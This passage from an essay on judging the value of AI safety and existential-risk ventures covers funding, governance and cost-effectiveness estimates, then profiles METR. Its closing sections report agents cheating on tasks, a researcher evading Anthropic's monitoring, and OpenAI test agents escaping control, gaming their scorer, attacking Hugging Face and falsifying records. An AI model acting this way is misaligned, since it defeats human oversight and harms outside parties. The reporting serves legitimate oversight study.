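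In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what critics had feared, since rivals now partly determine how careful Anthropic is.

There is also evidence that Anthropic has influence. A comment on *AI Safety Needs Startups* credits the company with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In September 2026, ANI reported that Dario Amodei had called for the industry to control the pace of AI development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the promise. A small nonprofit probably couldn't have drawn that response from OpenAI, but the pledges won't lower the risk until both companies carry them out.

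OpenAI's record in 2026 is similarly mixed. According to Reuters, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This meant giving up revenue, but OpenAI had also built the model that failed the tests.

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI and founded Mechanize in 2025 to automate as much work as possible. The company sells training environments to AI developers. Funders of forecasting research meant to reduce risk had therefore helped to train the founders of a company that tries to speed up AI.

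Mechanize's founders say openly that they think faster automation would be good for the world, so "drift" may be the wrong word. They disagree with many of Epoch's supporters about the danger. Kidd doubts that most AI safety startups could do much damage, but thought Mechanize might be an exception.

### Companies that sell safety

Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, runs a fund that invests in AI safety companies, so he has a financial interest in their success. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, an essay for the publication Transformer, he compares these companies to the cybersecurity industry, which he says makes the internet economy possible by letting people trust it. He expects AI safety to work the same way. But he says purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve existential threats from misaligned AI, which need public investment, international cooperation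 and research.

The cybersecurity comparison implies that if safety products give customers the confidence to adopt AI, they also bring more money into AI development. Ralston presents this as an advantage, but someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast would consider it harmful.

Whether a safety product raises or lowers risk depends on what the customer would have done without it. Suppose a developer is willing to release a system once it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. Its new system carries a 5% risk, so the developer holds it back. A safety company's product then reduces the risk to 0.9%, and the developer releases the system. The world's risk from this system has gone from zero to 0.9%. If the developer had been about to release the system anyway, the same product would have cut the risk from 5% to 0.9%.

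A developer may accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else, because it would bear only a small part of the loss. A customer's needs are most likely to match the public's when the causes of a catastrophe would first produce small failures that hurt the customer. A bank will pay to stop an AI agent from deceiving its staff, and the method might also work on a more capable and more dangerous agent. But a bank has much less reason to pay for a defence against a model that behaves perfectly until it can seize power, because the bank would see no failures to fix.

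Law and insurance can bring what customers will pay for closer to what reduces existential risk. Lucid Computing, one of the companies in Ralston's fund, verifies where a computer running an AI model is located. Few businesses would care about this for its own sake, but governments that restrict the use of advanced chips might require it. Another, the AI Underwriting Company, develops insurance standards for AI agents, which could make careless customers pay more. A third, Chimera Cybersecurity, protects small businesses from digital attacks, which is useful but probably has little effect on the risk of extinction.

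BlueDot's *AI Safety Needs Startups* agrees that markets are "terrible at pricing safety", but argues that companies may still be the best way to spread safety because they have more resources, quicker feedback and better distribution than the alternatives. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, claims that some products are both profitable and good for safety. The post makes this claim about AI systems that can automate months of safety research, and less confidently about superintelligent ones. Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation when the post appeared, so it would soon be testing the claim itself.

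After the launch of Mechanize prompted the question, Thibodeau (2025) asked in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* which AI startups are good for safety overall and how founders can show good faith under pressure. In the discussion, one person mentioned the argument that any AI startup does harm by attracting investment. Another thought being net positive was easy, since a company only has to avoid expected harm and help a little. That is a low bar for founders who could be doing something much more useful.

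Habryka predicted that many young founders will sell training environments to the big laboratories, and he thought these sales would probably make things worse. A commenter disagreed. The commenter thought people with deep knowledge of AI safety could usually find better work, but that safety-related environments still do some good because they can help teach models to behave well. The effect depends on what the environment teaches. One that rewards honesty about mistakes could reduce risk, while one that teaches a model to finish longer programming jobs mostly makes it more capable. But the laboratories decide what to buy, and a founder with salaries to pay may find it hard to refuse an order for the second kind.

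Drift is a serious worry for safety companies, but there are too few cases to know how often it happens. A commenter on *AI Safety Needs Startups* was extremely wary of the whole category because such plans had failed so many times before. Someone replied that there weren't enough examples to establish a pattern, and that Anthropic was the strongest one.

### How cautious founders and funders should be

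The leaders of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project wanted incubators to be careful, because the harm from a failed project could equal or exceed the benefit from a successful one. They were especially concerned about founders who fund their own work or rely on less established funders, because these founders' plans may go unchecked.

One critic thought the worry about ventures doing harm was overblown and feared that so much emphasis on it would discourage people from trying anything. The critic wanted funders to back a project if its expected value is positive, or at least to make sure that their portfolio as a whole has positive expected value.

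The critic is right that a possible harm shouldn't automatically rule out a project. But a project with negative expected value still makes a portfolio worse. Adding one with an expected value of −4 to a portfolio worth 100 reduces the total to 96. The two sides mainly disagree about how large and how likely the harms are, and for most ventures nobody has good figures.

A third view is that the option to close a harmful project matters most, and short grants provide that option. Suppose a venture has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 60 units of harm. Its expected value is 8 − 12 = −4. If a funder could spot half of the harmful cases early and stop them after only 6 units of harm, the expected harm would fall from 12 to 6.6 and the expected value would rise to 1.4, making the venture worth starting.

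This is the most practical of the three views, but it has limits. Nobody can take back a published description of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Closing an organisation is also difficult once people depend on it for their salaries. A commenter on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* thought even Charity Entrepreneurship founders were too slow to shut down badly performing projects. It is easier for founders working on existential risk to keep such projects going, because they usually lack the measurable results that Charity Entrepreneurship founders often have.

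### Safeguards

A public benefit corporation's charter does little to make directors protect the mission, so founders who want more protection have to give real power to someone outside the business. A charter also can't stop employees from leaving to start something else, as Epoch's researchers did.

OpenAI shows the limits of board power. Its nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent board therefore needs support from staff and investors, or at least a plan for operating without them.

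Funders can also ask for a board seat. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board, but he left in 2021, before ChatGPT made OpenAI a very large business.

Anthropic gave the power to choose a majority of its directors to a trust whose members hold no shares in the company. This should make the directors less dependent on investors, but Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

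Investors who share the mission can help at the start, when a founder is most likely to accept harmful conditions in exchange for money, but their influence usually shrinks as the company raises more. An investor who owns 10% of a company will own about 4% after four funding rounds if the company sells a fifth of itself to new investors in each. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Amazon and Google later invested billions. Founders who want their early investors to keep some control can give them a contractual veto over specific decisions, such as selling the company or changing its purpose.

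In a staged test, founders try a risky activity briefly and on a small scale before committing to it. For example, an advocacy group can try its message on a few officials before it starts a national campaign. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found that some funders were more willing to support risky projects if founders ran staged tests and had trusted advisers. The method works only if the test can't cause the harm it is meant to detect.

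In 2026, tests of AI models run with the evaluation company Irregular led to real intrusions into outside computer systems. Kidd's list of successful AI safety ventures in *AI safety undervalues founders* includes Irregular under its former name, Pattern Labs. So even a respected venture that measures danger can cause harm. Someone other than the evaluator and its client should check the barriers between such tests and outside systems beforehand, and have the authority to stop the test.

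## How can impact be estimated when the outcome cannot be observed?

An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, so nobody can count catastrophes to find out whether a venture worked. Suppose the risk this century is 10% and a venture lowers it to 9.9%. That would be a huge achievement, but there would most likely be no catastrophe by 2100 with or without the venture. A researcher would need to compare about 1.4 million worlds with the venture and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

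*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026) compares ten ways of valuing such work. Sempere says randomised trials are impossible because there is only one world, and so no control group. He recommends estimating intermediate outputs and checking for projects that are extremely good or bad value. He accepts expert intuition in moderation but rejects scoring checklists, because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily worth twice as much.

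All the feasible methods replace the outcome with either a proxy (something measurable, such as papers published) or somebody's judgement.

### Following a theory of change

An evaluator can break a venture's theory of change into steps and examine each one. In 2026, Founders Pledge described a grant to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its account of FAR.AI's earlier work includes all the usual steps.

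| Link | What happened | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request made directly | Repeat the test |
| Use by a decision-maker | Google built its own manipulation tests after FAR.AI told it | Ask Google, read its documents |
| Changed decision | Google cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points | Test older and newer models |
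| Lower risk | A catastrophe involving manipulative AI became less likely | No known way |

This is a better record than a list of publications because it includes a change in a product that millions of people use. Google acted after FAR.AI's disclosure, but that doesn't prove the disclosure was the reason. Founders Pledge notes that Google was the only major developer to track manipulation formally in its published safety framework, so Google might have built such tests anyway. An evaluator would want to know what Google had planned before it heard from FAR.AI.

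Many ventures reach only the second link. The EvalEval Coalition, another grantee, built a common data format for the results of AI tests, and CAISI, the American government body that tests AI models, adopted it. This shows that a decision-maker found the format useful, but the format lowers risk only if someone makes a better decision with it.

Credit is also hard to divide. If a rule change required both a venture to write a report and an official to champion it, each can truthfully claim the whole effect, and a donor who adds up the claims will count it twice. Shapley values, a method from game theory, would split the credit equally here. Calculating them properly requires knowing what every combination of participants would have achieved. As a rough substitute, Sempere suggests reducing a venture's estimated impact in proportion to the number of people the result needed.

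The probabilities of the steps multiply, so a plan can be unlikely to work even if every step sounds plausible. If a venture has a 50% chance of producing good work, a 40% chance that an official then uses it, a 30% chance that this changes a decision and a 10% chance that the decision matters, the plan has a 0.6% chance of working.

An evaluator who examines only the founders' intended path to impact can miss other effects. 80,000 Hours measured its work mainly by how many people changed careers, but thought these changes captured only a minority of its value. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere warns that he had made large errors in practice by estimating the measurable part of an organisation's impact and scaling it up to a total.

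### Expected value

An expected-value estimate puts a number on a venture's effect on existential risk, even though nobody can check that effect. Suppose a venture costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of lowering existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, success would save 80,000 lives on average. Multiplying by the 5% chance of success gives 4,000 expected lives saved, at $250 per life.

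The result changes a lot if 90% of the effect would have happened without the venture, or if the venture also has a 4% chance of raising the risk by the same amount. The last column shows the cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a common unit in this field.

| Assumptions | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per 0.01% of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of success | 4,000 | $250 | $200 million |
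| Only a tenth is counterfactual | 400 | $2,500 | $2 billion |
| 4% chance of equal harm | 800 | $1,250 | $1 billion |
| Both | 80 | $12,500 | $10 billion |

The chance of harm matters most because the estimate depends on a small difference between two guesses. If the chance of harm is 5% instead of 4%, the venture is expected to cause as many deaths as it prevents. If it is 6%, the venture is expected to cause 800 more deaths than it prevents.

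Only the price and the world's population come from records. The 5% chance of success has some indirect support if the evaluator can find similar ventures, such as earlier think tanks that tried to change a law. People who know the field can judge whether someone else would have done the work, although they may be wrong. There are too few known cases to estimate the chance of serious harm. No data support the figure of 0.001 percentage points, yet the result is directly proportional to it.

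The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too, but many people would survive it.

The estimate can also be expressed in years of life, to account for how much each person would lose. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only people already alive. It uses a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 to estimate that each would lose 32.5 years. On that basis, the 4,000 lives amount to 130,000 years, at a cost of about $8 per year of life.

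For asteroids, there is evidence for more of the inputs, because astronomers can count the objects and calculate their orbits. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* assumes that tracking and deflecting them would cost $250 million a year and stop half of those that threaten extinction. Toby Ord puts the risk at about one in a million this century. A hundred years of the programme would then cost $25 billion and lower the risk by one in two million. That is $5 trillion per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction, or roughly $6 million per expected life saved among people alive today.

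A government might still pay that much for asteroid defence, which would also prevent smaller disasters. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses $7 million as the value of a life to the US government. But the comparison is a reason to be wary of the $250 venture. Its low cost depends on a guess about how much it lowers the risk, while the asteroid programme looks expensive partly because scientists know enough to rule out a generous guess.

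Counting future people makes the totals far larger and less certain. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* considers futures with between 8 billion and 5 × 10⁵⁵ beings that matter morally. Lowering the total risk over all of humanity's future by 0.01% would then be equivalent to saving between 800,000 and 5 × 10⁵¹ lives. A venture that prevents a catastrophe this century therefore achieves less if another follows in the next.

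A funder choosing between two ventures that both reduce extinction risk can mostly ignore the size of the future, because it multiplies the value of both. The size of the future does matter when the funder is comparing such a venture with something like malaria nets.

### The price of 0.01%

Published figures for the cost of lowering existential risk by 0.01% vary widely, partly because people are answering different questions. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned a figure equivalent to $20 billion. Sempere thinks this was the most a funder could spend before global health became a better use of the money. His own early answer to a similar question was more than $70 billion.

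He now considers this the wrong question for someone choosing among existential risk projects. A good pair of headphones might be worth $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that when an excellent pair costs less than $500. In the same way, a funder should ask how cheaply anyone can lower the risk, not what lowering it is worth. He suggests three thresholds:

- **About $5.4 million.** This is roughly what the field could afford if it spent all its money, which he put at $3–15 billion, and removed the entire risk, which he put at 7–30%. Funders should be eager to pay for anything cheaper.
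- **About $27 million.** This is his middle estimate for technical AI safety research, with a range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. A venture that can't beat it is probably a worse use of money than more researchers.
- **About $3 billion.** This would be the price if humanity employed 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to remove a risk that was otherwise certain to destroy it. Funders should reject anything more expensive.

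In the simplest version of the estimate, the $1 million venture reduces existential risk at a cost of $200 million per 0.01%, which falls between the thresholds for funding eagerly and rejecting at once. With both corrections, the cost rises to $10 billion per 0.01% and fails even the weakest test. The thresholds can therefore separate very different projects, but not projects whose estimates vary this much with the assumptions.

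The benchmark for AI safety research is particularly fragile. Sempere guessed that the AI safety community had lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, and divided its cost by that figure. The median result of his simulation is about $27 million, but the average is about $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the community achieved almost nothing and the cost per unit of risk reduction was enormous. Averaging the risk reduced per dollar instead, then converting back to a cost, gives about $7 million. A funder who wants to maximise expected value should use this figure, but it gives most weight to the cases in which the community did best.

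SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected that the community might be smaller than Sempere assumed and might have lowered the risk by more than the estimate allowed. Either change would lower the estimated cost per unit of risk reduction.

Mistakes with units can also distort estimates. Sempere quotes default settings from a Rethink Priorities model as implying a cost of $1.6–4 million per 0.01% reduction in existential risk. Under the same settings, a 0.6% reduction costs $8–20 billion, or $130–330 million per 0.01%. This eightyfold discrepancy is easy to overlook because no observed result can contradict the estimate.

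### Counting research and attention

Some evaluators estimate a venture's more direct effects, such as how much research it adds, instead of estimating the risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published models that measured field-building programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist whose ability is average among machine-learning researchers, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Work counts for more if the researcher is more able or the topic is more relevant, and for less if it is done later. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it.

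| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for young people | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

According to these figures, the social event produced a year of research for every $35. That is possible only if it slightly changed what many established researchers did afterwards, and a small error in estimating that change would greatly alter the result. The figure is also of little use for estimating what a larger budget would achieve, because ten such events wouldn't necessarily attract ten times as many new people.

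The ranking depends on when research is most useful. CAIS assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so a year of research done eight years from now, when a student might finish a doctorate, is worth about a sixth as much as a year of research done today. Someone who expects better AI models to make research 20% more valuable each year would value it at more than four times as much as a year done today. The estimated value of training students therefore differs by a factor of about 26 between the two assumptions, even if there is no disagreement about what the programme did.

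QARYs are easier to check than changes in extinction risk, because an evaluator can find out what former participants work on. But they don't count the work of politicians or lobbyists, so using them would undervalue most policy ventures. They also don't measure how much a research year lowers the risk.

*How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* used a similar approach in 2025 as a first step towards comparing different kinds of AI safety work. It multiplied the minutes people spent watching by weights for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the evaluator agrees with that message. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying people the world's average income to watch would produce about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

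One creator objected that the evaluator had undercounted his viewing figures by an order of magnitude and overstated his costs. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. The evaluator was open to correcting the data, but stood by the costs because they included unpaid time. The creator also gave his own videos much higher weights for quality. Even before this disagreement about quality, the two scores differed by a factor of more than 20, although the videos are public and a website counts the audience.

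### Asking experts

An evaluator can also ask a panel of experts to judge a venture directly. In the Delphi method, each expert writes an estimate and the reasons for it, reads the others' reasons and then revises the estimate. Experts can also compare ventures in pairs. If an expert values venture A at five times B, and B at ten times C, they should value A at fifty times C. Asking them to compare A with C will show whether their judgements are consistent.

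Consistent judgements can still be wrong, and experts who have read the same arguments may share the same mistakes. Prices for reducing existential risk by 0.01% can also depend on one another. Linch Zhang, then at Rethink Priorities, suggested $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Another member of the community then derived a set of prices from Zhang's estimate in an unpublished document, so the two are not independent evidence.

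Expert time is also expensive. A contributor to *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects* thought expert assessments would be very useful to donors, but doubted they would improve on grantmakers' decisions enough to justify the cost. Sempere suggests that evaluators could add value by spending more time on each project, since the Long-Term Future Fund spends about an hour on each grant.

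An evaluator who lacks expertise may rely on what other funders do. Sempere did this when evaluating the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. He found its staff's testimony to Congress thoughtful but couldn't tell whether it had affected policy, so he gave weight to Open Philanthropy's continued support. If Open Philanthropy had been reassured by favourable outside evaluations, neither its support nor those evaluations would have added much evidence.

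### Forecasting intermediate outcomes

Forecasts make judgements easier to test. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy's grant investigators record predictions such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. If grantees reach about 70% of the milestones given this forecast, the investigators are well calibrated.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without telling good projects from bad, for example by giving every milestone a 50% chance when half of all milestones succeed. The Brier score measures both abilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's forecasts scored 0.217, of which poor calibration accounted for only 0.004. The investigators knew roughly how confident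 to be, but were only modestly better than the constant forecast at identifying which milestones grantees would reach.

Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and that the scored forecasts weren't a random sample. An investigator who likes a grantee may be more willing to count a vague milestone as met.

Forecasts are harder to learn from when the predicted outcome is closer to a reduction in existential risk. Prieto found no loss of accuracy over longer periods, but the predictions were about grants. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a track record of forecasts over ten years or more and found that many were too imprecise to score. A venture could also meet every milestone its funder predicted while working on the wrong problem.

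### Paying for results afterwards

It is sometimes easier to judge a project after seeing what it did, so a few funders have tried paying for results afterwards. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* explains how this works with impact certificates, which resemble shares in a charitable project. Investors fund the work by buying certificates at the start. If the project succeeds, a donor buys them from the investors at a higher price. In 2023 Manifund and the blogger Scott Alexander tried this with 18 forecasting projects and paid out $31,000.

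Manifund has since moved towards other kinds of grantmaking, but in *What happened to impact markets* it still defends these markets as the best of the known systems for coordinating philanthropy at scale. A commenter on the post objected that most of the work would have happened anyway, and that the promise of payment won't motivate people who doubt they will be paid.

After a few years, evaluators can find out whether an official used a report on existential risk, but not whether the report helped to prevent a catastrophe.

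Paying for results afterwards can also encourage harmful projects, according to *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, because investors profit when a project does good but pay nothing when it does harm. The $1 million venture from the earlier example has a 5% chance of success. Its certificates would be worth the same to investors whether its chance of doing equal harm was zero or 6%, even though at 6% it would do more harm than good on average.

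### When a few ventures produce most of the value

Impact in this field is probably heavy-tailed, so the results of a programme's cohorts, like those of a funder's grants, depend on luck. If one in 20 ventures produces nearly all the value, a cohort of 11 has a 57% chance of containing no such venture (0.95¹¹). Even a programme that selects and trains its founders well could therefore have disappointing cohorts more often than not.

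Evaluators also can't learn the programme's true success rate from one small cohort. If the cohort has no outstanding ventures, the rate appears to be zero, and if it has one, the rate appears to be 9%, nearly twice the true 5%.

Sempere expected new longtermist organisations to follow this pattern and thought about two years might be enough to tell which deserved more money. But he noted that funders in this field have no signal as reliable as revenue.

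However, this reasoning can be used to excuse any failure. If a programme has no visible results after ten years, the people running it could say that its great success hasn't happened yet, or that it has happened but nobody can see it.

One disappointing cohort is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates. Suppose a funder starts out thinking it equally likely that a programme produces one outstanding venture in 20 and that it never produces any. The funder should lower the chance that the programme is a good one as follows:

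| Ventures with no outstanding success | Chance that the programme is a good one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 11 | 36% |
| 33 | 16% |
| 55 | 6% |

After five disappointing cohorts of 11, bad luck is no longer a convincing explanation. The table assumes that the funder would recognise an outstanding venture. If the funder misses half of them, the first disappointing cohort lowers the chance only to 43%.

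When the outcome cannot be observed, a programme has to specify in advance the observable signs of an outstanding venture. Before its pilot, Catalyze set targets for at least 30% of its organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, and for the organisations to present at least four papers in total at leading machine-learning conferences within two years. Such targets are more useful than a general hope of lowering risk because a programme can clearly miss them. But raising money and presenting papers are early steps in a theory of change, and Catalyze could meet both targets without affecting any important decision.

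A better test would include the middle links in the causal chain. Before a cohort starts, the programme could name the kinds of decision it hopes its ventures will change and agree on who will judge the results. If, after several cohorts, no regulator, company or leading researcher could identify anything they had done differently because of one of its ventures, that would count heavily against the programme. So would a high rate of ventures that fail to produce even ordinary work, such as a usable report, which doesn't require rare luck.

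### Whether the work helped or hurt

Experts also disagree about whether a given piece of work raised or lowered the risk. Researchers who worried about AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more common. Supporters think it made models better behaved and gave safety researchers a practical tool. Critics think it turned awkward research systems into products people wanted to buy and sped up the race to build more powerful models, while leaving deeper problems unsolved.

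An accurate count of papers, users and citations can't settle whether the work lowers or raises the risk. If one expert thinks a line of research has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one unit per paper and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, they expect each paper to lower the risk by 0.2 units. A colleague who reverses the two probabilities expects each paper to raise it by 0.2 units. After 100 papers, their estimates differ by 40 units, and every further paper widens the gap.

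Audience size can also be a misleading measure of impact. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, made a film about swarms of small killer drones to build support for a ban on autonomous weapons. It reached a million views on YouTube, but the researcher Seth Baum said that many important people in international security policy received it poorly, and that this made it harder for the people behind the film to reach them.

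The problem extends to AI safety as a whole. Sempere's price for AI safety research counts only the good that the AI safety community may have done. He says the community's overall effect may be negative, because it drew attention to how powerful AI could become and helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggests that funders could choose projects that seem unlikely to do harm, accept some chance of a bad grant, or assume that AI already gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference. That assumption may be reasonable for a small training course in 2026, but it doesn't help with a venture that makes AI models more capable.

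An estimate should give the chance of harm as a separate number, preferably with input from someone who thinks the venture is a bad idea. A funder may also prefer a modest project that critics agree is helpful to one that has a higher average estimate but that half of them think is dangerous.

### Whether rough estimates are worth making

People who make rough estimates argue that funders can't avoid comparing ventures. A funder who gives $1 million to one venture and rejects another has implicitly compared them, and an explicit model lets other people see which assumptions they disagree with. For example, CAIS's discount rate may show two people who argue about whether to fund student programmes that they disagree about how soon research needs to happen.

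ALLFED studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear war. Its model gave about a 95% chance that extra money for its field would do more good than extra money for AI safety. When Sempere evaluated ALLFED using his own inputs in the model, the chance fell to about 50%. He concluded that the original figure was untrustworthy, but that the case for an organisation working on the problem was fairly solid because it still held under much less favourable assumptions.

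Critics think such estimates are falsely precise. The contributor who doubted the value of expert assessments thought that quantification could clarify a person's own intuitions, but that the uncertainty was so "irreducibly huge" that a charity evaluator might gain little from it. An estimate quoted without its caveats can also misrepresent what the person who made it believes. When Sempere put his own inputs into ALLFED's model to test a $100 million investment, he got a 15% chance that it would beat AI safety, but immediately said that he believed the true figure was higher.

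Even careful evaluations often contain mistakes. Sempere counted two significant errors in his earlier review of 24 grants, and significant errors about at least three of the ten posts in another evaluation. He didn't give an overall impact figure for any of the organisations he reviewed in 2021, because he would have had to resolve too many uncertainties and convert very different kinds of work into a common unit. When he published his thresholds in July 2026, some years after writing them, he doubted he could do such work again because he no longer thought it worth the effort, given how idiosyncratic funders are.

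Rough estimates are most useful for rejecting poor projects and finding the assumption that matters most. A venture that would be too expensive even if everything went well can be rejected without a more precise estimate. If the result depends mainly on whether an official will use the work, asking some officials will probably improve the decision more than spending another week on the model. But rough estimates are a poor basis for choosing between ventures that cost $150 million and $200 million per 0.01% reduction in existential risk if a small error in the estimated chance of harm could reverse their order.

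## What have individual ventures achieved?

The five ventures below work on different risks, and one of them has closed. They were chosen for variety, not at random, and all five are better known than a typical venture in this field. METR and Apollo Research test AI systems, SecureBio works on detecting and preventing pandemics, Alvea developed a vaccine, and ALLFED studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Each organisation's own reports are the best source for what it did, though they are weak evidence of how much difference it made.

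### METR

In 2022 Beth Barnes started ARC Evals, a team at the American nonprofit Alignment Research Center, to test AI models for dangerous abilities. She had previously worked at DeepMind and at OpenAI, where she checked code-writing models for misalignment before release (METR, *Beth Barnes*). ARC Evals offered an outside view of models that only their makers could examine closely. It became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023, after what METR's *Updates* calls an incubation period. In 2024 METR received support from the Audacious Project, which brings large donors together. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

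METR needs the cooperation of frontier AI companies but tries not to depend on their money. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it accepts no donations from their employees.

METR's best-known output is the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent has a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, although it may need only a few minutes for each.

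METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Laboratories and government institutes now use the measure. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* extended the trend to suggest that in 2027 AI systems might do tasks that take a person weeks. Both are forecasts, and it is harder to find decisions that they changed.

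In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a task set that is still useful in two years would need some tasks that take a person about 1,000 hours (16 × 2⁶), or half a working year, and METR would have to pay people to do them.

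The measure is also a weak guide to performance on ordinary work, where success is harder to score. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they thought the tools had made them faster. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to newer models, but the gap between test results and practical benefit could remain. Another problem is that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

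METR has a better claim to have changed decisions, through its influence on company safety policies. In September 2023 it described the parts of a "responsible scaling policy", in which a developer states in advance what precautions each dangerous ability would require. Anthropic published the first such policy that month, and by February 2025, according to METR, at least eight companies had similar policies. Some would probably have written one anyway, because governments asked for such commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A company can also weaken its policy later, as Anthropic did in 2026.

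For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort, though monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught this almost at once.

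Other people could do much of METR's work, which is the best argument that all this would have happened without it. AI companies employ their own evaluators, the British institute tests models before release, and Barnes could have stayed at a company. But a company's own staff can't supply an independent judgement, and a government institute answers to ministers who may want good relations with the industry. METR probably contributes most where outsiders have to see for themselves, as in the summer of 2026.

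### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had just published a list of questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer. The next day, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI.

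They worked there for six days over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so these agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how that program worked. Some also tried to falsify records of their own actions to get past a check that OpenAI hadn't built.

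METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that no information important to their conclusions was missing, except where they say so. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' results were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

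Wijk and colleagues also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on a company's invitation have an incentive to soften their criticism.

The investigation had some traceable effects. OpenAI used its findings in a report of its own, and supplied more data after the team pointed out gaps. METR's president gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate in September. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was also due to brief senators that month, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). In October, after three weeks of testing, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor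 its agents.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but pointed out that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

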